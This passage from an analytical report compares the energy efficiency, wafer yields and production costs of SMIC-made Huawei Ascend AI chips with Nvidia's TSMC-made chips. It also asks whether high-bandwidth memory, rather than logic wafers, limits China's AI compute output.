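N+3 matches TSMC's N6 in density, but that does not guarantee low power use. Ahmad and Wagner also compared the processor cores of the Kirin 9030, the N+3 phone chip they took apart, with Apple's. Apple's low-power core draws 1 W, compared with 4.5 W for Huawei's fastest core, and is 20% faster on integer work, so it does 5.4 times as much integer work per watt.

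That comparison exaggerates the effect of the process because it sets a large core running near its top speed against a small core built to save energy. A fairer match is the large core in Apple's M1 of 2020, made on TSMC's 5 nm process. At a similar 4.5 W, it is 57% faster than Huawei's large core. Part of that lead comes from design, since the Apple core does 35% more work per clock cycle. But a core that does more per cycle needs more transistors, and a denser process makes room for them, so the effects of design and process cannot be separated cleanly.

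Comparing successive Huawei chips gives a better view of SMIC's progress, and suggests that its latest process greatly improved density but improved energy efficiency unevenly. The middle-sized core in the Kirin 9030 has almost the same design as its predecessor on the older N+2 process but takes up about 22% less area. Its energy efficiency fell by 7% on integer work and rose by 16% on floating-point work (arithmetic with fractional numbers, the kind AI relies on). The smallest core's efficiency rose by 45% and 24%, respectively. Neither core could hold its rated top speed, which Ahmad and Wagner read as a sign of thermal, power or stability limits.

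TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) rates N+3 more favorably, describing its performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". Phone benchmarks cannot establish how efficient N+3 is for AI chips, which use different kinds of circuits and run at lower clock speeds. A reasonable working assumption is that N+3 is about as efficient as other 7 nm-class processes, or perhaps somewhat less so.

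Huawei hopes to recover some of the loss by stacking logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding. Stacking shortens the wires, which reduces their capacitance and allows a lower voltage at the same clock speed. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, Huawei claims a 41% gain in power efficiency on the same process. In its phone-chip tests, the voltage fell from 1.1 V to 0.9 V at equal performance. By the formula above, that voltage cut alone would reduce switching energy by a third and allow about 1.5 times as much work per joule, which supports the claim. A gain of that size is roughly equal to the gain from moving from 7 nm to 5 nm.

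Phones with stacked logic are already on sale. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a laboratory's reconstruction of the first such chip in October 2026, with a compute die on N+3 bonded to a second die on N+2. Stacking is harder for AI chips because they use hundreds of watts, and stacking concentrates that heat in a smaller area. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with stacked logic in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first.

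### CloudMatrix against Nvidia's rack

The best public comparison of whole AI systems is between Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimated that Huawei's system has almost twice the peak compute but draws 4.1 times the power, so it uses 2.5 times as much energy per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the same comparison in kilowatts, with slightly lower ratios.

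| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit compute, PFLOPS | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Power of the whole system, kW | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Watts per trillion operations a second | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |
| Watts per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 252 | 455 | 1.8 |
| Power per AI chip, including its share of the system, kW (calculated) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The process accounts for a factor of about 1.4, because Nvidia's chips use a 5 nm-class process and the 910C uses a 7 nm-class one. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from chip design and the rest of the system, including Huawei's much larger optical network. The comparison also makes SMIC look better than it should, because TSMC made the great majority of 910C dies, according to Patel and colleagues.

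Huawei's disadvantage shrinks for work that depends on memory bandwidth, such as generating a language model's answers, where it uses 1.8 times as much power as Nvidia for the same bandwidth. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, reports that each chip produced 1,943 tokens (word fragments) a second when the system ran the DeepSeek-R1 model. At 1.5 kW per chip, generating a million tokens takes about 0.2 kWh, not counting the chips that process the prompts. That is less than 2 cents of electricity at 8 cents per kWh.

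Zuo and colleagues also report more tokens per unit of peak compute than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. If that result holds, Huawei's electricity penalty per token would be smaller than the 2.3 in the table. But they compared software tuned for Huawei's hardware with other groups' results on older Nvidia chips, so the advantage may not hold against newer ones.

### One gigawatt, two kinds of chip

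Suppose a data centre can supply 1 GW to its computers all year. They would use 8.76 TWh, which costs about $700 million at an assumed price of 8 cents per kWh. Cooling and losses would add a similar percentage in every case below, so the table leaves them out. The middle column uses the factor of 1.4 from *Defying Moore* to show what Nvidia would get if it kept its design but had to use an older process.

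| | GB200 NVL72 | Same design on 7 nm-class | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 497,000 | n/a | 687,000 |
| Peak 16-bit compute, million PFLOPS | 1.24 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| H100-equivalents | 1.26 million | 0.88 million | 0.54 million |
| Electricity per H100-equivalent per year | $560 | $790 | $1,290 |

The electricity bill is the same in every column, but the site gets less compute from older-node chips. Matching the Nvidia site's output with CloudMatrix systems would take 2.3 GW, 1.6 million chips and an extra $920 million of electricity a year.

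Rubin, Blackwell's successor, makes the gap in 2026 wider than 2.3 times, mostly through better design. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, according to Epoch AI, which would make a Rubin site about 12 times as productive as the CloudMatrix one. The 5.4 figure probably describes a favourable workload. Rubin's peak 4-bit rate is only 2.6 times that of the B300, so it would also have to use half as much power to give a 5.4-fold gain in peak compute per megawatt. On peak compute, the gap is well short of 12 times.

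### When does electricity cost more than the chip?

*AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the disadvantage of 7 nm-class chips at today's prices. It argues that the energy costs of older AI chips "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels", and puts their overall costs and slowdowns at ten times or more those of the newest chips.

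Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000 and assumes $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. A chip that accounts for 1.5 kW, like the 910C, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kWh. Over five years that comes to $5,100, a quarter of the assumed price of the 950DT. The next table shows how many years of continuous use it takes for the electricity to cost as much as the chip.

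| Cost of the chip | 4 cents per kWh | 8 cents per kWh | 12 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 39 years | 20 years | 13 years |
| $5,000 | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| $2,000 | 4 years | 2 years | 1.3 years |

For a buyer paying market prices, the electricity a chip uses over its useful life costs less than the chip itself. For a government or company that makes its own chips, the relevant cost is the production cost, which may be far below the selling price. If a chip costs $5,000 or less to make, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour becomes the larger expense within about five years.

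Once a chip is paid for, its owner weighs the cost of its electricity against the price and electricity cost of a new one. When new chips are on sale, it can pay to retire an old chip that still works. After a cutoff there may be nothing better to buy, so owners would keep old chips running as long as the compute is worth more than the electricity.

Where power is scarce, using less efficient chips also has a cost beyond the electricity bill. A company that can get only 1 GW and has plenty of customers loses the extra money that better chips would have earned on the same site. That loss can be much larger than the electricity bill, which is why American buyers care so much about performance per watt.

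### Would power or chips set the limit?

Either chips or new power supply limits how much compute a country can add in a year. In the United States, the limit has often been power. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips but not power, noting that since 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

Consumption figures support the same conclusion. In 2025, China used a little over 10,000 TWh of electricity, about 5% more than the year before, and the United States used a little over 4,000 TWh, about 2% more. The increase was equal to about 57 GW of continuous demand in China and about 10 GW in the United States. Spare capacity could be larger or smaller than this growth in use, particularly in the places where companies want to build.

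AI chips take up very different shares of that growth in the United States and China. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026, 5.9 million chips, would need about 12 GW at the GB200's 2 kW per chip, and newer racks probably need more. That is more than a year's growth in American consumption, though buyers will install some of the chips outside the United States. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would need about 2.2 GW at the 910C's rate, or 0.2% of China's electricity use. A 1 GW site filled with 910Cs would have used most of the 800,000 chips Huawei made in 2025.

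China would still have a margin at much higher production. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory supply, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At CloudMatrix's efficiency, those would need 22 to 33 GW, around half of one year's growth in Chinese electricity consumption.

For countries that lose their leading-edge supply, a cutoff would at first relieve the shortage of power. Older-node chips need more electricity per operation, but there would be far fewer of them. If they use twice as much per operation, they could replace half of the lost compute before new data centres needed as much power as before the cutoff. If they use only 1.4 times as much, which is the process penalty alone, they could replace 70%. If the compute added each year fell to a quarter, new chips would need half as much power as before, even at twice the electricity per operation. Some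 of the sites and grid capacity planned for leading-edge chips would go unused.

Power would become a limit later if older-node production kept growing without gains in efficiency. If Huawei's output doubled every year from 2026 and each unit of compute kept using as much electricity as it does now, new chips would need 35 GW in 2030 and 70 GW in 2031, more than China's entire present yearly growth in consumption. Better designs, lower clock speeds and stacked logic would delay this.

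## What does older-node compute cost to make?

On a well-run 7 nm-class line, AI compute would probably cost 1.2 to 1.7 times as much to make as on the 5 nm-class process that Nvidia uses for Blackwell. At SMIC it costs closer to four times as much, mostly because each Huawei chip provides much less compute. That is still less than buyers now pay Nvidia for the same amount of compute.

### How many working dies come out of a wafer

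Fabs charge by the wafer, so the price of a die depends on how many good ones each wafer yields. AnySilicon, a trade site for chip buyers, gives the example of a $5,000 wafer that holds 1,000 small dies. If 80% of them work, each good die costs $6.25. The buyer then pays for testing, cutting, packaging and a final test.

AI dies are far larger. A common approximation for the number that fit on a wafer is

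N = πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

where r is the wafer's radius (150 mm) and A is the area of the die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², or 65 of 800 mm².

The share that work is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the defect density. D × A is the average number of defects on a die. If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a die, the formula gives the share of dies with none.

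SMIC does not publish its defect density, but Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip. Solving 0.70 = e^(−1.37 × D) gives about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that density to larger dies.

| Die | Area, mm² | Dies that fit | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working silicon per wafer, cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 | 440 |
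| Ascend 950 logic die | about 400 | 143 | 35% | 51 | 203 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | about 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 | 95 |
| Close to the largest printable die | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 | 65 |

The formula somewhat underestimates yield for large dies because real defects tend to cluster, leaving several on some dies and none on others. A second formula, yield = (1 + D × A/α)^(−α), allows for clustering, with a smaller α meaning stronger clustering. With α = 2, and D reset so that the phone chip still yields 70%, the three larger dies yield 41%, 26% and 22%. Chip companies can also switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die, which is easy on an AI chip because it consists of many identical cores. A yield of 12% at 800 mm² is therefore pessimistic, although yields are still far lower for large dies than for small ones.

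### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Both Huawei AI chips in the table use two logic dies. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer gives enough working dies for 7 of the older 910Cs or 25 of the newer 950s. Each 950 has 60% as much silicon as a 910C, but the wafer gives over three times as many chips, so the smaller die roughly doubles the working silicon from each wafer.

Shrinking the die from 665 mm² to 400 mm² would have gained much less at TSMC. For Nvidia's Blackwell dies of about 800 mm², Epoch AI models a yield between 40% and 70%, with 60% the most likely. A 60% yield implies about 0.06 defects per square centimetre, a quarter of the figure for SMIC. At TSMC's defect density, the smaller die would add only about 27% more working silicon. The larger gain at SMIC supports Epoch AI's view that Huawei shrank its dies because it was moving there.

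Huawei may not be able to stay with small dies. It plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970 in 2028, but SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%. Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain must come from larger dies, more dies in each package, or both. Larger dies would bring back the yield problem unless SMIC reduces defects first.

### What a wafer costs

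CSET's 2020 model is the best-known cost comparison between nodes. It estimated what TSMC charged for a wafer by adding the cost of the fab equipment used up in making it to the foundry's other costs and profit.

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price of the silicon in one chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| Chips per wafer (calculated) | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |

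In CSET's comparison, a 7 nm chip and a 5 nm chip with the same number of transistors came out at almost the same price. Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan* (2020) reports that CSET started from a 610 mm² processor on 5 nm with 90.7 billion transistors and kept the transistor count the same on the older nodes. By the table's figures, the 7 nm version would cover about 1,090 mm². That is more than a lithography machine can print as one die, so a real product would need two. Press summaries wrongly described both chips as dies of about 600 mm². A 7 nm wafer holds as many dies of that size as a 5 nm wafer does, so at equal area the 7 nm die would have cost about $131.

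In CSET's model, which left out memory, a transistor cost about the same on 7 nm as on 5 nm. Leiphone lists $238 for the silicon, $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing. Memory alone now costs several times the $426 total.

Foundries rarely publish prices, so current figures come from analysts and the trade press.

| Process | Price per 12-inch wafer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm-class (4NP) | $17,000 | Epoch AI |
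| 3 nm | $20,000, or $25,000–27,000 | TrendForce, two reports |
| 2 nm | about $30,000 | TrendForce |
| 1.6 nm-class (A16) | $45,000 (rumoured) | Tom's Hardware |

Both 3 nm prices appear in TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025), which took the lower from EE Times and the higher from supply-chain sources. The A16 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*. In 2020 commentators expected 5 nm wafers to become cheaper as the process matured, but if Epoch AI's estimate is right, their price has hardly changed.

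There is no good current price quote for 7 nm wafers. According to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*, TSMC told customers in 2026 that every process at 7 nm and newer would cost more. The increase includes 7 nm even though TSMC's output at 6 and 7 nm had fallen by November 2025 as Nvidia and other large customers moved to newer processes (TrendForce, 2025). The calculations below assume $10,000 for a 7 nm-class wafer, a little above CSET's figure.

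Before counting defects, a transistor made on TSMC's N6 process at $10,000 a wafer costs about the same as one made on N3P at $20,000 a wafer, and a fifth less than one made on N3P at $26,000. In other estimates, the older node costs more per transistor. *Defying Moore* lists the cost of a transistor, relative to 12 nm, at 0.62 on 7 nm and 0.50 on 3 nm, so the 7 nm transistor costs 24% more. Multiplying the same study's wafer prices by its area figures widens the gap to 84%, because those area figures assume a much bigger shrink from 7 nm to 3 nm than teardowns have measured.

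PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* reports a claim by Google's Milind Shah that the cost of 100 million logic gates has been flat since 28 nm, and that 5 nm and 3 nm are slightly more expensive. The magazine doubts this, pointing out that Nvidia's chips in one product class went from 3.5 billion transistors in 2012 to about 35 billion in the RTX 4070. Neither Shah nor the magazine claims that a transistor on 7 nm costs several times as much as one on 3 nm. The larger cost of using an older node comes from its less capable transistors and from the memory and packaging that each slower chip still needs.

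### What multipatterning adds

SMIC's wafers probably cost more than TSMC's at similar dimensions because SMIC has to print its finest layers in two to four passes, a method called multipatterning. Each pass needs its own mask (the stencil that carries the pattern), and the wafer also has to be etched, cleaned and measured along the way. When a layer needs three passes, a scanner can finish that layer on only a third as many wafers per hour, so the fab needs more scanners and etching machines for the same output.

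Every pass can also ruin dies, either by adding a particle or by landing a few nanometres out of line with the previous pattern. CSET's 5 nm wafer has up to 14 EUV layers. If DUV needed three passes for each of them, and every pass of either kind had an illustrative 99.5% chance of leaving a given die unharmed, 14 EUV passes would leave 93% of dies unharmed and 42 DUV passes would leave 81%.

EUV is expensive too. Each machine reportedly cost $120 million in 2020, and the case for using it at 7 nm was not overwhelming. TSMC's first 7 nm process, which made Nvidia's A100, used only DUV. DUV's disadvantage grows at the finer dimensions that SMIC is now trying to reach. The technology leaker Jukanlosreve, cited by Wccftech, estimates that SMIC's 5 nm-class process would cost about 50% more because of DUV. This is the only available figure for the extra cost, and it rests on an unnamed source.

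Sanctions also raise SMIC's costs. Shilov wrote in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* that foreign suppliers were reluctant to service advanced machines in China, which led to more breakdowns and more defective chips. A fab in South Korea or the United States using the same DUV machines would not have this problem. SMIC's costs are therefore a poor guide to what an older node would cost in case C, where chipmakers everywhere lose the leading edge but keep their suppliers.

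### How many of SMIC's dies work?

Estimates of SMIC's yield on large AI dies start at about 20%. The last column below converts each estimate to a 400 mm² die at the same defect density, assuming the original is for a 665 mm² die.

| Estimate | Product | Yield | Equivalent at 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, for early 2024 | Ascend | about 20% | 38% |
| Mizuho, 2025 | Ascend 910 series | about 30% | 48% |
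| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30% | 48% |
| Financial Times, February 2025 | Ascend 910C | nearly 40% | 58% |
| Morgan Stanley, forecast for 2027 | Ascend 910B | 70% | 81% |

The two banks' figures come from Wccftech, including its article *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, by Tsai and Li, summarises the newspaper's 2025 report, which relied on industry sources. Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield, which TrendForce describes as the industry standard for similar chips.

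Epoch AI's phone-chip assumption implies a yield of 18% at 665 mm², or 26% with clustered defects, which is at the low end of this range. A 40% yield would imply about 0.14 defects per square centimetre instead of 0.26, and each wafer would give 83 working Ascend 950 dies instead of 51. Most of these figures are consistent with a defect density that was high in 2024 and has since fallen by perhaps half. A more precise estimate is difficult because the reports do not explain whether they count single dies or finished two-die chips, which also fail if the packaging does.

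The claim that the Ascend line became profitable at a 40% yield is weak evidence about SMIC, because TSMC had made most of the 910C's dies. SMIC's accounts are better evidence, and they suggest that yields remained a problem. Its net profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $173 million on revenue of $2.49 billion, a margin of about 7%, and TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) links the thin margin partly to 7 nm yields.

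A rumour from another leaker put the yield of SMIC's 5 nm-class process at 60–70%. Jukanlosreve's source said it was made up, and Wccftech treated it with caution. Even if the figure is right for a phone chip, the yield for a much larger AI chip would be far lower. At the defect density that gives a 137 mm² die a 65% yield, a 665 mm² die yields about 12%.

### From a die to a finished chip

Working dies are a small part of an AI chip's cost. Epoch AI estimates the production cost of Nvidia's B200, the original Blackwell chip, from a $17,000 wafer, two dies at about 60% yield, and 192 GB of HBM at $14–17 per gigabyte. Between 65% and 95% of packages work, and the dies and memory in a failed package are lost. Live in the Future, a technology site, quotes Epoch AI's total as $5,700 to $7,300, against a selling price of around $35,000.

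The next table rebuilds that estimate and repeats it for two older-node chips. The middle column is a B200 of the same size on a 7 nm-class process that works as well as TSMC's. The last column is Huawei's Ascend 950DT, with a wafer price of $15,000, which is $10,000 plus a rumoured 50% premium for DUV. All three use memory at $15 per gigabyte and an 80% package yield. The B200's packaging cost is what remains of a $6,500 total after the other costs, and the other two columns reuse it.

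| | B200, 5 nm-class | Same chip area, 7 nm-class | Ascend 950DT, SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working dies per wafer | 39 | 39 | 51 |
| Two logic dies | $870 | $510 | $590 |
| Memory | $2,880 | $2,880 | $2,160 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $940 | $850 | $690 |
| Packaging, other parts and testing | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Production cost | $6,500 | $6,050 | $5,240 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 2.5 | 1.3–2.0 | 0.5 |
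| Production cost per H100e | $2,600 | $3,100–4,500 | $10,500 |
| H100e per wafer | 49 | 26–38 | 13 |

The middle column gives a range because the older chip may lose only transistor density, or may also lose as much clock speed as *Defying Moore* implies. The older chip has cheaper silicon than the B200 and costs more per unit of compute only because the same memory and packaging support less arithmetic. It would compare less favorably with Rubin, which uses an even denser process.

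Huawei's 950DT costs less to make than Nvidia's B200, but its cost per H100e is four times as high, mainly because it has only a fifth of the B200's compute. Better yields would hardly change this, since even doubling SMIC's wafer cost or halving the number of working dies would add only about $740 to the cost of a 950DT. Doubling the price Huawei pays for memory would add $2,700, and Chinese memory makers are still new to HBM.

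These figures exclude design, which a company pays for once however many chips it sells. Leiphone cites the market researcher International Business Strategies for a design cost of $63 million at 28 nm and $476 million at 5 nm. At Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 1.5 million chips, $476 million comes to about $320 per chip. At 100,000 chips, it comes to about $4,800 each, nearly as much as making the 950DT. Teaching notes from the University of Cambridge put the engineering and masks for a modest 45 nm chip at about $8 million. After a cutoff, large designers could afford to move their chips to an older node, but a firm or country that needed only a few thousand chips would find it hard to justify its own design.

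### Compute per dollar

The price gap is currently a little narrower than the gap in production cost. The table compares Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT using Epoch AI's prices. The 950DT's price is an assumption, because no authoritative figure exists.

| | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | about $40,000 | $20,000 (assumed) | |
| Peak 4-bit compute | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 6.75 |
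| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 |
| Peak compute per dollar | 0.34 TFLOPS | 0.10 TFLOPS | 3.4 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | 1 |

Adding five years of electricity at 8 cents per kWh raises Nvidia's advantage in compute per dollar only from 3.4 times to 3.6 times. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the two chips cost the same per unit of useful bandwidth. Nvidia's better software probably widens its lead in practice.

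The comparison depends heavily on the assumed price. If Huawei charged $10,000, the 950DT would offer twice the B300's bandwidth per dollar, and the gap in compute per dollar would fall to a factor of 1.7. By the estimate above, that price would still cover the cost of production.

Morgan Stanley's figures for the previous generation suggest a smaller gap. The bank put the 910B at 50,000 yuan and the 910C at 110,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 and $15,000. These are probably selling prices, although Wccftech describes them as the cost to Huawei. At a 30% yield, a wafer gives 24 working 910B dies, so a cost of $7,000 each would imply a wafer cost of about $170,000, several times the price of a wafer on TSMC's newest process.

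At $15,000, the 910C provides 0.8 PFLOPS of 16-bit compute, or about 0.05 TFLOPS per dollar. A $35,000 B200 provides 0.07, only 1.4 times as much. The difference between 1.4 and 3.4 comes partly from price and partly from Nvidia's emphasis on 4-bit arithmetic.

### When would buyers pay the difference?

A company that can buy a B300 has little reason to choose a 950DT, except perhaps for memory-bound work. Chinese AI companies use more domestic chips than they used to, but Epoch AI finds that they still turn to Nvidia's when they can get them.

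A buyer with no access to better chips needs compute that earns more than it costs, even if Nvidia's would be cheaper. If a chip runs continuously for five years on electricity at 8 cents per kWh, a 950DT at the assumed $20,000 costs about $1.15 per H100e-hour, and a B200 at $35,000 costs about 38 cents. Servers, networks, buildings and interest would add to both figures, but more to the 950DT's because it takes five of them to match one B200. After a cutoff, uses of AI worth clearly more than the 950DT's cost per H100e-hour would continue, and those worth less would stop.

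A government that owned the whole supply chain could count only production costs, which would bring the 950DT's cost down to about 47 cents an hour. It might accept a higher cost for military or scientific work.

If a cutoff took away Nvidia's own supply, as in cases A and C, the price of compute would rise even if compute cost little more to produce. Buyers already pay about $14,000 per H100e for a B200, more than five times what it costs to make. That price is also three to five times the estimated cost of making the same compute on a good 7 nm-class line, and a third more than the cost at SMIC. Nvidia or a successor could therefore sell older-node chips at today's price per unit of compute and still make a profit. There would be demand for these chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that AI companies want to expand their compute faster than supply chains allow, and that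 five of the largest American buyers plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026.

Production cost is small relative to a budget of that size. Replacing a quarter of Nvidia's estimated 2026 output of 23 million H100e would cost $18–26 billion on good 7 nm-class lines, or $60 billion at SMIC's cost per H100e.

Other industries would also bear some of the cost. Fortune (2026) describes chipmakers moving shared production lines from ordinary chips to AI chips because AI chips earn more, which raises the price of ordinary chips. After a cutoff, AI companies would bid against makers of phones, cars and network equipment for 7 nm wafers, and would probably outbid many of them.

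Buyers could outbid other users for existing wafers sooner than they could add new capacity. By CSET's 2020 figures, 7 nm capacity takes about $14,000 of investment for each wafer a fab can process in a year, so a new fab making 10,000 wafers a month would cost around $1.7 billion. That is small compared with AI budgets, but the fab would take years to build. Until then, wafers would be the scarce input, and a wafer used for the Ascend 950DT provides 13 H100e, compared with 49 for one used for the B200.

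## Would memory or packaging run out before logic wafers?

Which input runs out first depends on what the cutoff takes away. In China, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out first by a wide margin. Chinese companies can make enough HBM in 2026 for so few AI chips that SMIC would need little more than 1% of its 7 nm-class capacity to make the logic dies. If Taiwan stopped producing, the rest of the world would have plenty of memory but too little packaging and too few 7 nm wafers.

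### What the wafers alone could make

A SMIC wafer gives about 50 working Ascend 950 dies, enough for 25 chips of about 0.5 H100e each, or roughly 13 H100e. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If all of it went to Ascend dies, a year's output would be

60,000 × 12 × 25 × 0.5 = 9 million H100e

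That is ten times the 0.88 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

This calculation overstates what SMIC could supply. It leaves out phone chips and other Chinese designers' AI chips, which need the same wafers, and assumes that the fab runs at full capacity and every package works. If half the wafers went to Ascend dies, each wafer yielded half as many good dies, and a fifth of the packages failed, the result would be 1.8 million H100e, still twice Huawei's expected output.

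The largest omission is memory. The full 9 million H100e would take 18 million Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI expects the HBM version to ship with 96 GB in 2026, so those chips would need 1.7 billion GB, about as much as Nvidia's entire 2026 output of 5.9 million chips with 288 GB each. Chinese memory makers will probably supply Huawei with 23 million GB, enough for 240,000 chips. SMIC could make the logic for those chips from 800 wafers a month.

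Patel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in September 2025. They calculated that domestic HBM would support 250,000 to 300,000 of the older Ascend 910C in 2026, while SMIC's logic capacity would support over 5 million. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI takes its figures for Chinese HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and colleagues' article. China's requests in the 2025 trade talks are better corroboration. According to the same article, China asked Washington to loosen its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

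### How HBM is made

HBM is a stack of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each DRAM wafer and fills them with copper to form connections called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, cuts it into dies and stacks 8 to 16 of them on a base die. The base die passes data between the stack and the interposer underneath.

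SK hynix's newest stacks, which are HBM4, fit more than 20,000 vias and 16,148 solder bumps on a footprint of 12.8 by 11 mm, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hot Chips 2026*, a German report on the company's presentation. One stack holds up to 48 GB and delivers over 2 TB/s. If adding each layer succeeded 99% of the time, an illustrative figure, 92% of 8-layer stacks would work but only 85% of 16-layer ones.

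Manufacturers join the layers in two ways. One method places a film between the dies and presses them together one at a time with heat. It works well with warped dies, but it is slow and traps heat. SK hynix instead melts the solder across the whole stack at once and injects a liquid filler, which is faster and removes heat better but requires flatter dies.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4 will raise this towards four times.

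SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the world's HBM. China's main producer is CXMT, followed by the much smaller XMC. CXMT is a large maker of ordinary DRAM, with capacity of about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, and its Chinese competitors are expanding too. CXMT is short of the tools and skills for making vias and stacking chips. Patel and colleagues report that the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building lines for both steps, and that CXMT can still buy via-making equipment from Japan.

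SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that these are year-end rates and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Those two assumptions cut its estimate for 2026 by a factor of four, so they matter more than most of its others. Without them, Huawei could make about a million chips with domestic HBM that year, but SMIC would still need only 3,200 wafers a month for the logic.

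### Why the limit would shift back to logic

Imports made up for the shortage until 2026. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the weeks between. Chinese companies accumulated 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

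Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a hypothetical Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors, how much usable memory each company has and how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
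| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The total for 2026 is much larger than the 25-fold gap in the companies' actual output because it leaves out Huawei's stockpile, its smuggled HBM and its chips with other kinds of memory.

By 2028, Nvidia's better chips would account for almost as much of the gap as its larger memory supply. But its ninefold advantage in compute per gigabyte partly reflects how much logic each company chooses to pair with its memory. Huawei's 96 GB chip has 192 GB of memory per H100e of compute, while Nvidia's 2026 chips average about 74 GB. With logic wafers to spare, Huawei could pair its scarce memory with more logic dies. Doubling the logic on all its 2026 chips that use domestic HBM would take another 800 wafers a month. The extra compute would help mainly with prompt processing.

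The 2028 figure also depends heavily on the Rubin Ultra, a chip Nvidia has not finished. Early reports described it with 1 TB of memory, and later ones described versions with as little as 192 GB. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. If the chip had 1 TB, the same calculation would give Nvidia an advantage in compute per gigabyte of a factor of 2 to 3 instead of 9.

Logic wafers would become the limit again if Chinese HBM production grew as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030. If each wafer yielded 13 H100e, plus 20% from the density gain expected from SMIC's next process, the scenario's 12 to 18 million H100e would take 64,000 to 96,000 wafers a month. Huawei's AI chips alone would then take more than SMIC's entire 2026 capacity at 7 nm and below.

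Smuggling could bring that point forward. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei obtained ten times its domestic supply in 2028, more than $40 billion worth, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

### Which memory would survive without Taiwan?

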